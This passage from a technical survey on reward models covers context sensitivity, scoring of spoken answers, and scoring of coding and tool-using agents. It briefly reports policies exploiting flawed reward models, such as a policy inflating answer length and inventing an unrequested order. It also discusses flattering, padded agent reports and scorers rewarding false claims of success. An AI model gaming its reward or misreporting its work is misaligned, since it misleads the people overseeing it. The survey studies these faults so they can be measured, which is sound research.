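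The RPR dataset also omits much of what matters for voice, agent and operator-configured responses. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo ruled out criteria about "overly superficial aspects" such as level of detail or simplicity, and none of the 40 categories from which it drew criteria concerns spoken delivery or agent work. The prompts are mostly in English, and the conversations are single-turn. Success on RPR shows that a scorer can respond to some contexts, but a team still needs its own pairs to test the context it cares about.

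### Instructions that should overturn the ranking

Pitis and colleagues also added two extreme instructions to ordinary comparisons. The *nonsense* instruction sets up a game in which the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, so agreement with the original preferences should fall to 50%. The *negative* instruction is a request for examples of how an assistant should not respond, with higher ratings for poor responses, so agreement should fall below 50%.

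The next table shows agreement with voters on 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The last column estimates the share of rankings that the negative instruction reversed. If an instruction reverses the same share g of the rankings that agree with voters and of those that disagree, agreement changes from a to a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g, so g is the drop in agreement divided by 2a − 1.

| Scorer | No instruction (%) | Nonsense (%) | Negative (%) | Rankings reversed by the negative instruction (%) |
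|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 10 |
| Mistral RM | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 23 |
| Prometheus-2 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 21 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 72.7 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 74 |

The two reward models and the two smaller judges still preferred the better answer in most cases. The large judges reversed most of their rankings but left about a quarter unchanged.

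The nonsense result is hard to interpret because the instruction contains two different requests. A scorer that rewards the more nonsensical response should fall below 50%, while one that rates at random should stay at 50%. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score cannot rate at random. The negative instruction has a clear correct answer, but no real operator would write it. Also, a reward model trained only to output a score has not been trained to follow instructions about rating.

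A criterion changed UltraRM's ranking correctly in about 75% of RPR pairs, but the negative instruction reversed only about 10% of its Arena rankings. The condition d > |m| probably explains the difference. Both responses in an RPR pair are supposed to be good, so the standing preference m should be small and a modest effect of context can overturn it. In an Arena pair, one answer is often plainly better, and the same effect is too weak to reverse the ranking. This is a conjecture because Pitis and colleagues do not report score gaps, but anyone who repeats the test can check it.

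The conjecture matters for deployment tests because chat-trained reward models often score some formats much higher by default. If a model strongly favors lists, a note that the user is on the telephone has to outweigh that whole advantage to change the ranking. Such a model could do well on RPR and still rank the bulleted answer first for a caller.

### One relevant line in a long profile

Real contexts are usually longer than one sentence. An operator's instructions may run to several pages, with a single line about format. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests scorers when most of the context is irrelevant. It gives them long descriptions of simulated users and has them choose which of two responses each user would prefer.

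Each user description combines values with style preferences. The values come from 18 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Each respondent's answers were rewritten as about 200 statements. The style preferences cover length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, with two options for each. Combining the 18 sets of values with the 16 possible styles gives 288 user profiles.

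For each of 24 conversations, Ghate and colleagues took a question that people had asked a language model, had GPT-4o write two answers with opposing stances, and rewrote the answers in different styles. Combining 288 profiles, 24 conversations, four style families and six kinds of comparison gives 165,888 comparisons. In one item, the question is "Should I believe in God?" and the deciding line, "God is not important in my life", appears among statements about neighbours, courts, trade unions and immigration.

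The best scorers chose the right response in less than 75% of cases when given the full profile, but accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant lines. Ghate and colleagues use "reward model" for both judges and trained reward models, but the two groups performed differently.

Of the two trained reward models, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B got roughly 56 to 59% right with the full value and style profile, depending on the user group and on whether the input said to prioritize values or style. When one response had the user's preferred stance, the other had the preferred style, and the input did not say which mattered more, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B chose the preferred style 46.6 points more often than the preferred stance. This was the largest difference among the six scorers, whose average was 32.8 points.

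Among the four judges, GPT-4.1-Mini reached about 67% when it answered directly and up to 73.5% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached about 71% without that step. These models probably beat Skywork-Llama partly because they are larger and more capable in general. Llama-3.1-8B, a judge of the same size and family as the Skywork model, got about 59 to 64%. Training a model only to output a score may therefore lower accuracy by a few points, but this comparison covers only one pair of models, and their input formats differed.

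The figure of over 99% needs careful interpretation because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1, a strong judge, chose perfectly when it saw just the relevant lines. This filter is reasonable, since it removes items whose responses fail to express the intended difference. But it also largely guarantees near-perfect accuracy for GPT-4.1 with the short context, which need not hold for an 8B reward model. Skywork-Llama might fail to find the deciding line, or it might find the line but be unable to apply it. Running it on the relevant lines alone would show which. A score near 95% would suggest that it has trouble finding the line, and a score near 60% that it has trouble applying it.

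The profile's length does not fully explain why the scorers favoured style. The full profile has about 200 lines on values and only four on style. In a control run, Ghate and colleagues cut the values to four statements, at least one of them relevant, and the scorers still favoured style. A long profile can also contain lines that support different answers. For example, the user for whom God is unimportant also agrees that religion is mainly about following norms and ceremonies. The answer key depends on a single line, so some of the recorded errors may be defensible readings of the whole profile.

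The number of comparisons makes the results look more precise than they are. If all 165,888 were independent, the sampling error near 75% would be about 0.2 points. But they share 24 conversations, and if each conversation counted only once, the error would be about 17 points. The uncertainty about a scorer's performance on new topics is somewhere between these figures. The large gap between the two conditions would exceed the error across most of that range, but differences of 1 or 2 points between scorers might not.

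### Deleting the context

Testers can also delete context and see how much accuracy falls. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on the HH-RLHF conversations. They removed more and more of each validation conversation, starting from the beginning, and had the model choose between the same two responses each time.

| Context tokens removed | Accuracy (%) |
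|---|---|
| None | 72.0 |
| 50% | 71.9 |
| 90% | 68.5 |
| 97% | 61.8 |

The model lost only 3.5 points when nine tenths of the context was removed. Dou and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut and was judging mainly by the response, but the experiment does not support quite so strong a conclusion.

The order of deletion matters most. Dou and colleagues used language models to mark which parts of each context matter to the response's quality. These parts appeared throughout the conversation but were concentrated near its end, because a response normally answers the last message. Deleting from the beginning therefore removes the most useful text last. At that stage, deleting only another 7% of the tokens lowered accuracy by a further 6.6 points, so the model was evidently using the text near the end.

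A response also reveals much of its prompt. A reader can infer the question from an answer that begins "To get red wine out of a wool carpet", and could often tell which of two such answers is better without any context. HH-RLHF does not consist of preference reversal pairs, so accuracy after deletion partly measures how little its preference labels depend on the earlier text. A human control would help, because if people who saw only the last tenth of each conversation also lost about 3.5 points, the model's small loss would not indicate a fault.

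Dou and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weights with which the network draws on each part of the input as it computes the score. The special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of the context received most of the weight. Each fifth of the context received little, but the context as a whole received at least as much attention as the response in all but one of the seven groups of layers. Dou and colleagues note that heavy attention to special tokens is common in language models. A small weight on the context at the final token also does not prove that the context had little influence, because earlier layers can already have carried information from it into the response tokens.

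They also report that the model attended more to the context when it chose correctly than when it did not. The published attention weights add up to about 1 within the context in both groups, so they can show how attention was distributed across the context but not how much the context received in total. When the model chose incorrectly, more of that attention fell on the last tenth of the context. This is consistent with the model relying too much on the latest message, though harder conversations could produce the same pattern.

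The remaining evidence comes closer to a reversal test. Dou and colleagues edited some conversations by hand so that a good response no longer suited them, and the reward stayed high, going from 2.87 to 2.95 in their illustration. But Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt, so the scores of one response under two different contexts are not directly comparable. The test needs a second response that suits the edited conversation. If the original response still scored higher than that one, the reward model would clearly have failed.

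These objections weaken the general claim that reward models ignore context, but an operator still has reason to worry. System prompts sit at the start of the input, and when Dou and colleagues deleted half the text there, performance fell by about 0.1 points. In training data of this kind, the opening text almost never decides which response is better, so training does little to teach a reward model to use it. Extending this result to system prompts is a prediction, because the deleted text was earlier conversation, and the experiment covers a single 8B model.

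A more informative experiment would combine deletion with reversal pairs. The tester puts the deciding line ("a synthesiser will read this answer aloud") into a realistic context and counts the correct flips, then deletes only that line and counts again. The flips should disappear, and any that remain must come from other clues in the input. The tester then restores the line and tries it at the start, middle and end of short, medium and long surrounding text. With 200 pairs and four scores per pair, these nine combinations require 7,200 scores. If the flips are frequent only when the line is close to the response, the reward model can apply the instruction but does not reliably do so when the line is where operators put it.

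## Scoring answers that will be spoken aloud

A listener hears an answer at the speaker's pace and cannot skim it. Bullets, brackets and bold type help readers but can't be heard. Length also matters more in speech. At 150 words a minute, a common speaking pace, a 200-word answer takes 80 seconds, even if the caller only needed the last sentence. A reward model for spoken answers therefore has to be trained on ratings from people who listened to them, and scoring some qualities also requires the audio.

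### One answer through a speech synthesiser

Suppose a caller asks how to descale a coffee machine, and the policy writes this:

```
**Descaling (every 2–3 months)**
- Fill the tank with 1 L water + 1 sachet descaler
- Hold **CLEAN** for 5 s
- Run 2 rinse cycles (see p. 14)
```

In most voice products, a language model writes the text and a separate text-to-speech system reads it out. That system first turns numbers, symbols and abbreviations into words, a step called text normalisation. It has to decide whether "1 L" means "one litre" or "one ell", whether the dash in "2–3" means "to" or "minus", and whether the full stop in "p. 14" ends a sentence. It then chooses pronunciations, pauses and pitch, and generates the sound. It relies heavily on punctuation to place pauses, so bulleted lines without full stops can run together.

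Even if the system makes every choice correctly, the caller may hear "Descaling every two to three months fill the tank with one litre water plus one sachet descaler hold clean for five seconds run two rinse cycles see page fourteen." The bold type that marked CLEAN as the name of a button has gone, and the caller may not have the manual. A version for the ear might be:

"You should descale it every two or three months. Start by filling the tank with a litre of water and one sachet of descaler. Tell me when you've done that, and I'll take you through the next step."

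The second version takes about 15 seconds to say. It gives one of the three steps and leaves the other two until the caller is ready, which someone reading on a screen would probably consider a fault. Removing the symbols from the first version would not have produced the second.

*Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) estimated how much of an answer is lost in speech by synthesising answers, transcribing the audio with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the original text. For questions to a coffee shop's assistant, the word error rate was 52% for answers from Qwen3-4B, a small language model given no instructions about speech, and 26% for reference answers written to be spoken. The gap probably overstates the problem because the recogniser writes numbers as words, so a price written as "$3.45" counts as an error even when the synthesiser says it correctly.

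### What listeners mark down

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the same answers by reading and by listening. They took 80 questions from Dolly-15K, a public set of requests, after removing those that nobody would make by voice, such as requests for code. GPT-4 wrote the answers and a commercial synthesiser read them aloud. Three people rated each answer on six scales from 0 to 2, and they did not see the text in the audio task.

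| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Informativeness | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three ratings fell by statistically significant amounts. An answer could lose points on length for being too short or too long, but 90% of the lower length ratings were for being too long, and 87.5% of the lower informativeness ratings were for giving too much information.

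Helpfulness ratings did not change at all, so a team that plays answers to annotators and asks only which is more helpful may miss the fault. The question has to mention listening or ask which answer the annotator would rather hear. Raters also agreed least about length, which is a reason to have several people judge each pair. But survey participants rated answers one at a time, so the results do not show how often listening reverses a choice between two answers.

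### Training on comparisons that people heard

Cho and colleagues then collected SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 comparisons made entirely by listening. To get answers of varied quality, they combined three language models, three randomness settings and four system prompts, which ranged from a bare mention of a voice assistant to detailed rules for speech. These 36 combinations and the dataset's original answers gave 37 sources and 666 possible pairings. Annotators heard the two answers in random order and had to listen to both in full before choosing.

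The reward model trained on these comparisons still takes text as input, so listening affects only the labels. It can learn to score long lists lower, but it cannot detect that the synthesiser mispronounced a name. The labels also depend on the synthesiser used in the study. If that synthesiser skips asterisks, listeners have no reason to reject responses that contain them, and the reward model may not learn to penalise asterisks for a product whose synthesiser reads them aloud.

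Every comparison in SpeechPref concerns speech, so this reward model does not need a note about the setting. If a team used it to score both spoken and chat responses, it would fail to account for context just as a chat-trained model does.

Cho and colleagues trained two open models, OLMo 7B and Falcon 7B, with PPO and DPO. They also tried a detailed prompt containing rules from radio journalism, with and without sample answers. The table shows some of the results, all for models that are now old. The scores come from a separate reward model that was trained on SpeechPref but not used in any of the PPO runs.

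| Policy | Words per answer | Characters that cannot be voiced | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, simple prompt | 211 | 9.2 | −0.38 |
| OLMo, rules and samples | 109 | 3.3 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 5.7 | −0.09 |
| OLMo, DPO with rules and samples | 96 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Falcon, simple prompt | 45 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Falcon, rules and samples | 48 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Falcon, DPO | 41 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
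| Falcon, DPO with rules and samples | 51 | 0.8 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 182 | 35.1 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4, rules and samples | 40 | 0.3 | 1.98 |

In listening tests of 60 pairs each, every method beat the same model with the simple prompt, by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points. DPO with rules and samples also beat rules and samples alone, by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Listeners preferred this combined method or called a tie 76.2% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 75.3% according to its introduction. That difference is much smaller than the sampling error on 60 pairs, which is about 11 points either way. PPO did no better than DPO, losing narrowly with OLMo and tying with Falcon.

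Falcon's best version wrote slightly longer answers than the original and used more characters that can't be spoken, yet its reward-model score rose by one point. A plain length penalty would have pushed it in the wrong direction. OLMo's answers initially lasted well over a minute, so a penalty would have helped. Listeners want an answer of the right length, which depends on the question and on what the policy already does.

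Annotators' reasons for their preferences show how easily training can overshoot. They cited a better follow-up question in 37% of the cases where they preferred the trained Falcon to the prompted one. A closing offer of more information is usually padding on a screen, but it lets telephone callers choose how much to hear. The trained Falcon sometimes made the offer and left out the answer. Asked for help avoiding credit card debt, it said it could give some tips and asked whether the user would like to know more. In 32% of the cases where annotators preferred GPT-4, they did so because it had answered the question.

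The PPO versions with the highest reward sometimes failed more crudely, writing degenerate text or repeating one rigid pattern, so Cho and colleagues had to read samples before choosing a version to test. A team that trains with a speech reward model should likewise listen to answers from several points in the training run.

### Prompting the policy and rewriting its answers

Prompting alone cut GPT-4's average answer from 182 words to about 40, or from 73 seconds of speech to 16 at 150 words a minute. Listeners preferred the prompted answers or called a tie in 88.3% of comparisons. GPT-4 still used lists or other content unsuited to speech in 13.6% of its answers, although it was told not to. The trained Falcon model did so in 1.2%.

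Harder questions make such lapses more likely. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) reports that models prompted for speech did especially badly on SciBench, a set of science problems, because they slipped back into written-style working. The evidence comes from small or old models, and current ones may follow these instructions more reliably. A chat-trained reward model would still favor written-style answers during training, contrary to the instructions.

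Vendors' advice offers little help with scoring spoken answers. OpenAI's *Seven tips for prompting voice agents with the Realtime API* suggests short sample phrases, an instruction to vary them, and clear rules for inaudible callers. It does not mention markdown or lists in spoken answers, perhaps because the Realtime models generate speech directly. It recommends bullets and capital letters in the prompt itself, so a reward model given such a prompt will receive heavily formatted text meant to produce speech. A tester should check that the model does not reward answers for matching the prompt's formatting.

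Developers can also let the policy write as usual and have a second model rewrite the answer. They already use this kind of rewriting when they turn written data into speech for training. The rewriting prompt in *Audio Interaction Model* (2026) removes markdown, web addresses and emojis and spells out numbers. The rules in *MOSS-Speech* (2025) also break up long sentences, put reasoning before the answer, and allow a little repetition with phrases such as "in short", which a chat annotator might well mark down.

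Rewriting adds delay in live use. Thonet and colleagues applied an existing method, PolyNorm, to Qwen3-4B's answers about the coffee shop. This raised the answers' score on an automatic 1-to-5 check for symbols, digits and similar patterns from 3.84 to 4.92 with no loss of helpfulness, but it also increased the time to generate each answer from 1.6 seconds to 3.4. A rewriter also can't start until it has complete sentences.

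If a product has a rewriter, the reward model should score the rewriter's output, because that is what the caller will hear. Scoring the draft would penalise the policy for symbols that never reach the synthesiser. A rewriter that only normalises text does not postpone steps, so the policy still needs feedback about length and order.

### High accuracy on pairs, poor results in training

Thonet and colleagues also trained reward models for speech, and their results are a reason to be careful about choosing one by its accuracy. They built 262 pairs of coffee-shop answers and 300 pairs of recipe answers. In each pair, the chosen answer spells everything out for a speech synthesiser, and the rejected one uses digits, abbreviations, symbols or web addresses. After training on 100 pairs, a conventional reward model with 4 billion parameters scored the chosen answer higher in 99.6% of unseen coffee-shop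 pairs and 99.8% of unseen recipe pairs.

Policies trained with this reward model nevertheless did worse than the main alternative. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lengthened the average coffee-shop answer from 186 to 1,339 characters. When asked the price of banana bread, the trained policy still wrote "$3.45" and then said it would place an order the customer had not made.

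A likely explanation is that each chosen answer differs from the rejected one in several ways at once and is usually longer. "$3.45" has 5 characters and "three dollars and forty-five cents" has 34, though both take the same time to say. A reward model can separate such pairs using digits, web addresses or length, and its accuracy does not show which it has used. If it uses length, the policy can earn reward in training by writing more. Rewriting answers to change one feature at a time would have exposed this before the training run.

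The alternative scorer is easier to inspect. GPT-5.1 examined the training pairs and proposed 40 features, such as abbreviation density and conversational tone. Qwen3-4B rates each answer from 1 to 5 on every feature, and the reward is a weighted sum of the ratings:

reward = λ₁ × rating₁ + λ₂ × rating₂ + … + λ₄₀ × rating₄₀.

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts only the 40 weights. This scorer was less accurate on pairs, at 98.4% for the coffee shop and 91.4% for recipes. Thonet and colleagues then used the two reward models in the same training procedure, in which the policy writes ten answers to each prompt and learns from the highest-scoring ones. The feature-based scorer consistently produced better policies.

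Its weights show what it learned from the pairs. For the coffee shop, compact numbers have a weight of −0.50 and spelled-out numbers +0.33, as one would hope for spoken answers. But enthusiasm has +0.17 and promotional language +0.10, although neither makes text easier to synthesise, and conciseness has −0.12. Setting the weight for conciseness to zero shortened the average answer from 435 characters to 336 and left the pattern score almost unchanged. A team could remove the weight for enthusiasm in the same way, but could not do this as directly with a conventional reward model.

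Fourteen people then listened to answers to 20 questions and rated them from 0 to 100. The policy trained with the feature-based scorer averaged 68.3, compared with 55.9 for DPO and 51.4 for prompting. The listeners did not rate the policies trained with the conventional reward model, so the comparison between the two scorers relies on automatic measures. The pattern score agreed well with the listeners overall (rank correlation 0.84), but it can miss errors that any listener would catch. For example, the feature-based policy gave the price of the banana bread as "three point forty-five dollars", which the pattern score missed because the phrase contains no digits or symbols.

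### Spoken style and the sound of speech

All these scorers take text as input. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, trained one that also takes audio. They used two kinds of comparison to test separately whether scorers recognise a spoken style and whether they recognise a natural voice.

*Colloquialness pairs* contrast a written-style dialogue with a rewrite in casual spoken English. Language models wrote both versions, and the same synthesiser produced the audio for both with the same settings, so only the wording differs. *Modality pairs* keep the words the same and vary the sound. The chosen version is a recording of people talking, taken from YouTube, a television series or studio dialogues, and the rejected one is a synthetic imitation.

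The reward model starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that keeps scores near zero. An instruction in the input names the criterion, so one model can score both style and sound. The next table gives accuracy on ESDR-Bench, the accompanying test set, where random guessing would get 50%.

| Scorer | Colloquialness (%) | Modality (%) |
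|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.80 | 72.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.60 | 55.41 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 98.00 | 51.12 |
| Qwen3 Omni 30B | 97.20 | 58.18 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni 7B | 49.20 | 51.85 |
| Transcription, then GPT-4o | 75.20 | 55.38 |
| SDiaReward 3B | 92.00 | 88.62 |
| SDiaReward 7B | 97.20 | 96.61 |

A capable judge can evidently apply a preference for spoken style when its prompt describes one. Qwen2.5 Omni 7B could not do so until training raised its accuracy from 49.2% to 97.2%, so a team with a small judge should test it before relying on instructions. The large judges were not good at judging sound, although they took in the audio. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in more than a quarter of pairs. Judging sound seems to need both audio input and training on comparisons in which the sound matters.

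High accuracy on style shows only that a judge can find certain features of casual speech. The language models that wrote the casual versions were told to add fillers such as "um", hesitations and sentence fragments, and the judges' prompt lists the same features as signs of quality. Nobody asked callers whether they want a pharmacy's assistant to talk this way. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for brevity, which callers do care about. This benchmark for voice agents includes a judge that rates whether an answer is brief enough to follow by ear. The judge's agreement with human linguists was 0.823, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and two linguists agreed with each other at 0.825. In products with a separate synthesiser, the judge needs only the language model's text, not audio.

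The modality labels have a similar weakness, because the human recording wins by definition. Lu and colleagues had people judge 20 randomly chosen pairs, and the judges agreed with the labels only 76.7% of the time, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The 7B model's overall accuracy is 96.7%, which seems too high for human preference alone to explain, so the model may partly be detecting synthetic speech.

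Lu and colleagues tested this possibility with three synthesisers absent from the reward model's training data. The model still preferred the human recording in 90.9 to 98.3% of pairs. A fake-audio detector scored only 38.6% on one synthesiser, which suggests that the reward model relies on different cues. But the detector did well on the other two, and beat the reward model on one of them by 94.5% to 90.9%, so the test is inconclusive.

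In most voice products, the scorer also has to choose between answers from the same synthesiser, so telling people from machines is the wrong comparison. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy with their reward model, leaving that to future work. The model trims or pads each episode to 30 seconds, although the average dialogue in the data lasts 40 seconds.

The instruction that names the criterion is a simple form of conditioning, but the data do little to make the model use it. Style pairs come with the style instruction and sound pairs with the sound instruction. No pair appears under both with opposite labels, so a model could ignore the instruction and score whichever response is more casual or sounds more human higher. Preference reversal pairs would test whether the model uses the instruction. For example, if one pair contains a casual dialogue in a synthetic voice and a formal one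 in a human voice, the preferred dialogue should change with the instruction.

Scoring requires the audio when the voice may say the wrong words. A caller who hears one wrong character in a booking code can't tell, and the error doesn't appear in the written answer. Bogavelli and colleagues use an audio judge to check that spoken codes, dates and amounts match the intended text. The judge's agreement with people was 0.777, compared with 0.754 between two people. So general audio models can be useful for checking what a voice said, even though they are poor at judging how natural it sounded.

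### Other speech scorers and the missing markdown test

Several other teams have built scorers for speech, mostly to judge content, delivery or timing. In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an audio model on a new dataset, ChatReward-30K, to reason about a spoken reply before scoring it. They report 91.5% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) analyses the meaning of a conversation and the timing of its turns separately, then gives a single score of 0 or 1. This score can reject a conversation that fails on meaning or timing, but it cannot rank two acceptable answers by how easy they are to follow.

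Lu and colleagues describe SpeechJudge as scoring single synthesised utterances, and ParaS2S as considering tone and emotion but often depending on hand-defined features. On ESDR-Bench, SpeechJudge and another dedicated scorer, SageLM, scored close to 50% for both style and sound. The benchmark uses conversations of several turns, so these results may be weak evidence of how well the two scorers perform on the tasks they were built for. They do show that a scorer described as a speech model won't necessarily suit a particular voice product.

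No one appears to have published a test of how a chat-trained reward model scores markdown in answers that people have also heard. Thonet and colleagues' pairs come closest, but they were used to train new reward models. The expectation that chat-trained models will favour markdown in voice answers therefore combines two separate findings, that these models favour lists in text and that listeners dislike long, dense answers.

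A team could run the missing test with three versions of each answer: the original markdown, the same words without the symbols, and a rewrite meant to be spoken. Listeners would compare all three through the product's own synthesiser, and the reward model would score the texts with and without a note that the answer will be spoken. If listeners reject only the original, filtering out the symbols before synthesis will fix the problem. If they also prefer the rewrite to the stripped version, the answer is poorly organised for speech, and the reward model has to learn that preference too.

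## Scoring coding agents and tool-using agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file editor or a booking system, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results. When scoring a trajectory, a reward model can favor the wrong style, such as praise for the user, restated plans, long closing summaries or chatty code comments. It can also misjudge the work by giving a high score to a wrong tool call or a false claim of success.

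Training on chat can cause two faults in a scorer. It can favor a style that reads well in conversation, and it can miss wrong tool calls, which are errors in any style, because chat comparisons contain few tool calls from which to learn what a correct one looks like. A team needs to know which fault its scorer has, because reducing a preference for long messages won't help a scorer that can't detect a wrong date in a booking.

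### Two reports of the same edit

Suppose a developer asks for a web form to stop accepting empty email addresses. Two agents make the same correct edit with identical tool calls. One reports:

"Empty addresses now raise a validation error (forms.py, line 42). All 18 tests pass."

The other writes:

"Great catch! Validating input is essential for a robust application. Here's what I did: I opened the form, found the email field and added a check, so empty addresses now raise a validation error (forms.py, line 42). All 18 tests pass. Would you like me to add similar checks to the other fields?"

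A chat-trained scorer would probably prefer the longer report, since many such scorers favour length and some judges favour flattery. This prediction is uncertain because scorers differ widely on cheerful openings, some newer ones lean towards concise answers, and there appears to be no controlled measurement of how reward models score padding in agents' messages.

The second report has about 40 extra words, or roughly 50 tokens. Over 50 steps with similar padding, the agent writes 2,500 extra tokens. It may also have to read them again, depending on the *harness*, the software that runs the loop and connects the model to its tools. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compare the source code of eleven harnesses, the simplest of which, Mini-SWE-Agent, keeps an unlimited history. If the model receives the full history at every step, p tokens of padding in each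 of n steps add

p × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. For 50 tokens and 50 steps that is 61,250. Caching makes repeated input cheaper, and one large source file can outweigh all the padding, so the bill may not matter much. A supervisor who reads everything has 2,000 more words to get through, which takes about eight minutes at 240 words a minute.

Developers of agents try to suppress verbosity. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the prompt for Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, includes the line "Users complain you are too verbose". They also compared releases of eight harnesses three months apart and found that rules about behaviour were moving out of the prompt and into configuration settings. A scorer that receives only the prompt may therefore miss a rule the agent has to follow.

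A team can measure how much a reward model favors padding, and whether that preference outweighs correctness, by scoring four versions of one trajectory: correct and plain, correct and padded, wrong and plain, wrong and padded. The padded versions keep every call, result and fact unchanged. If padding adds 0.8 to the score and the error subtracts only 0.5, the padded wrong run scores higher than the plain correct one, and best-of-n selection between the two would pick the wrong run. If padding adds 0.2, it changes the ranking only between runs of nearly equal quality.

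### Padding and progress reports

Some messages that look like padding help a person supervise the agent. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers using a coding agent followed its work live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They stopped it early in 11% of prompts, which is hard to do sensibly without knowing what the agent is doing. Afterwards, they reviewed the code changes for 67% of these responses but the explanations for only 31%, and they ranked detailed explanations as the least important of the agent's features.

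All 13 developers observed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) kept some control over how the agent carried out the task. One of them always reviewed the agent's plan, even when the task was unfamiliar. This suggests that stating a plan before the work starts may be useful, but repeating it at the end probably isn't.

However, developers don't always choose to read what they need. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users found a coding agent more helpful than a chatbot but reported understanding their code less well. A developer who skips an explanation now might take longer to fix the code when it breaks later.

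A length penalty cannot separate useful progress notes from filler. "The second caller of parse_date expects local time, so I'm changing both" is about as long as a compliment and a restated request, but it gives the supervisor a chance to object. The test above therefore also needs a version with short, informative progress notes. A developer at the screen may want these notes, while someone who leaves a job running overnight may only want the final report, so the same two trajectories can form a preference reversal pair.

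### Judging a single tool call

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces FC-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on tool calls alone. It has 1,500 requests with known correct calls from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use. 25 language models attempted the requests, and their wrong attempts serve as the rejected responses. Wrong parameter values account for 650 pairs and wrong function names for 403. In one pair, the only mistake is a player count of 5 instead of 6. Because the responses contain no prose, a reward model's preference for padding cannot explain a wrong choice.

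IBM researchers tested eight reward models that score well on RewardBench. Most transferred poorly to tool calls, though a few did better. Six large judge models, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, all exceeded 80% accuracy. The researchers then trained their own reward model, ToolRM, on 180,000 pairs. It receives the descriptions of the available tools, the conversation and the proposed call, and its 14-billion-parameter version had the highest accuracy. Some of that lead may come from training on pairs built like those in the test, with a known correct call and a language model's wrong attempt. But using ToolRM to select responses also improved results on other tool-use benchmarks, by up to 25% on average, so what it learned was not specific to one test.

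Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) introduce a second model called ToolRM in *One Model to Critique Them All*, a judge that reasons in words before choosing a response. They found the wrong answers in FC-RewardBench too easy for strong scorers, so they built TRBench-BFCL, a harder set of 2,983 pairs that adds multi-turn conversations and takes its wrong responses from seven leading models.

| Scorer | How it scores | Accuracy (%) | Multi-turn part (%) |
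|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRM (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | Judge trained on tool use | 71.87 | 52.12 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | General reward model | 71.17 | 61.21 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | General reward model | 70.23 | 59.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Judge | 64.23 | 41.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | Judge | 57.59 | 33.54 |

On these figures, general reward models beat a frontier judge of the time and nearly matched the specialist, but the counting rule favours them. A judge compares both responses at once, and Li, Tu and colleagues counted it correct only if it chose the better response in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would get 25%, and one that always chose the first response would get zero. A reward model scores each response separately, so it would get 50% by guessing. The rule is a sensible check on judges, but the table understates how often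 they are right in a single comparison. It probably also understates the specialist's lead over the general reward models, because ToolRM was scored under the stricter rule.

The general reward models still performed well above chance. A model trained on ordinary preferences can evidently learn something about tool calls, even if it also rewards the wrong style.

### Judging one step in a longer run

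A *process reward model* scores individual steps instead of the final result, which lets a system abandon a bad run early. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 984 pairs, each with the history so far, a correct next action and a wrong one. For some pairs, they placed a model at a given point in a known good run and recorded where its next action differed. For others, they let a model attempt the whole task, then had a language model find the first mistake in each failed run and propose a correction. Three models then checked the labels, and people agreed with the result for 96% of a sample of 100 pairs.

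A scorer needs the details of the tools an agent uses. In one example, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The rejected action copies them by giving their full paths, which would work on most computers, but this copy tool accepts only files in the current directory. The correct action moves to the files' directory first, but a scorer without the tool's description would have no reason to prefer it.

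| Scorer | GTA (%) | ToolTalk (%) | BFCL (%) | ToolSandbox (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
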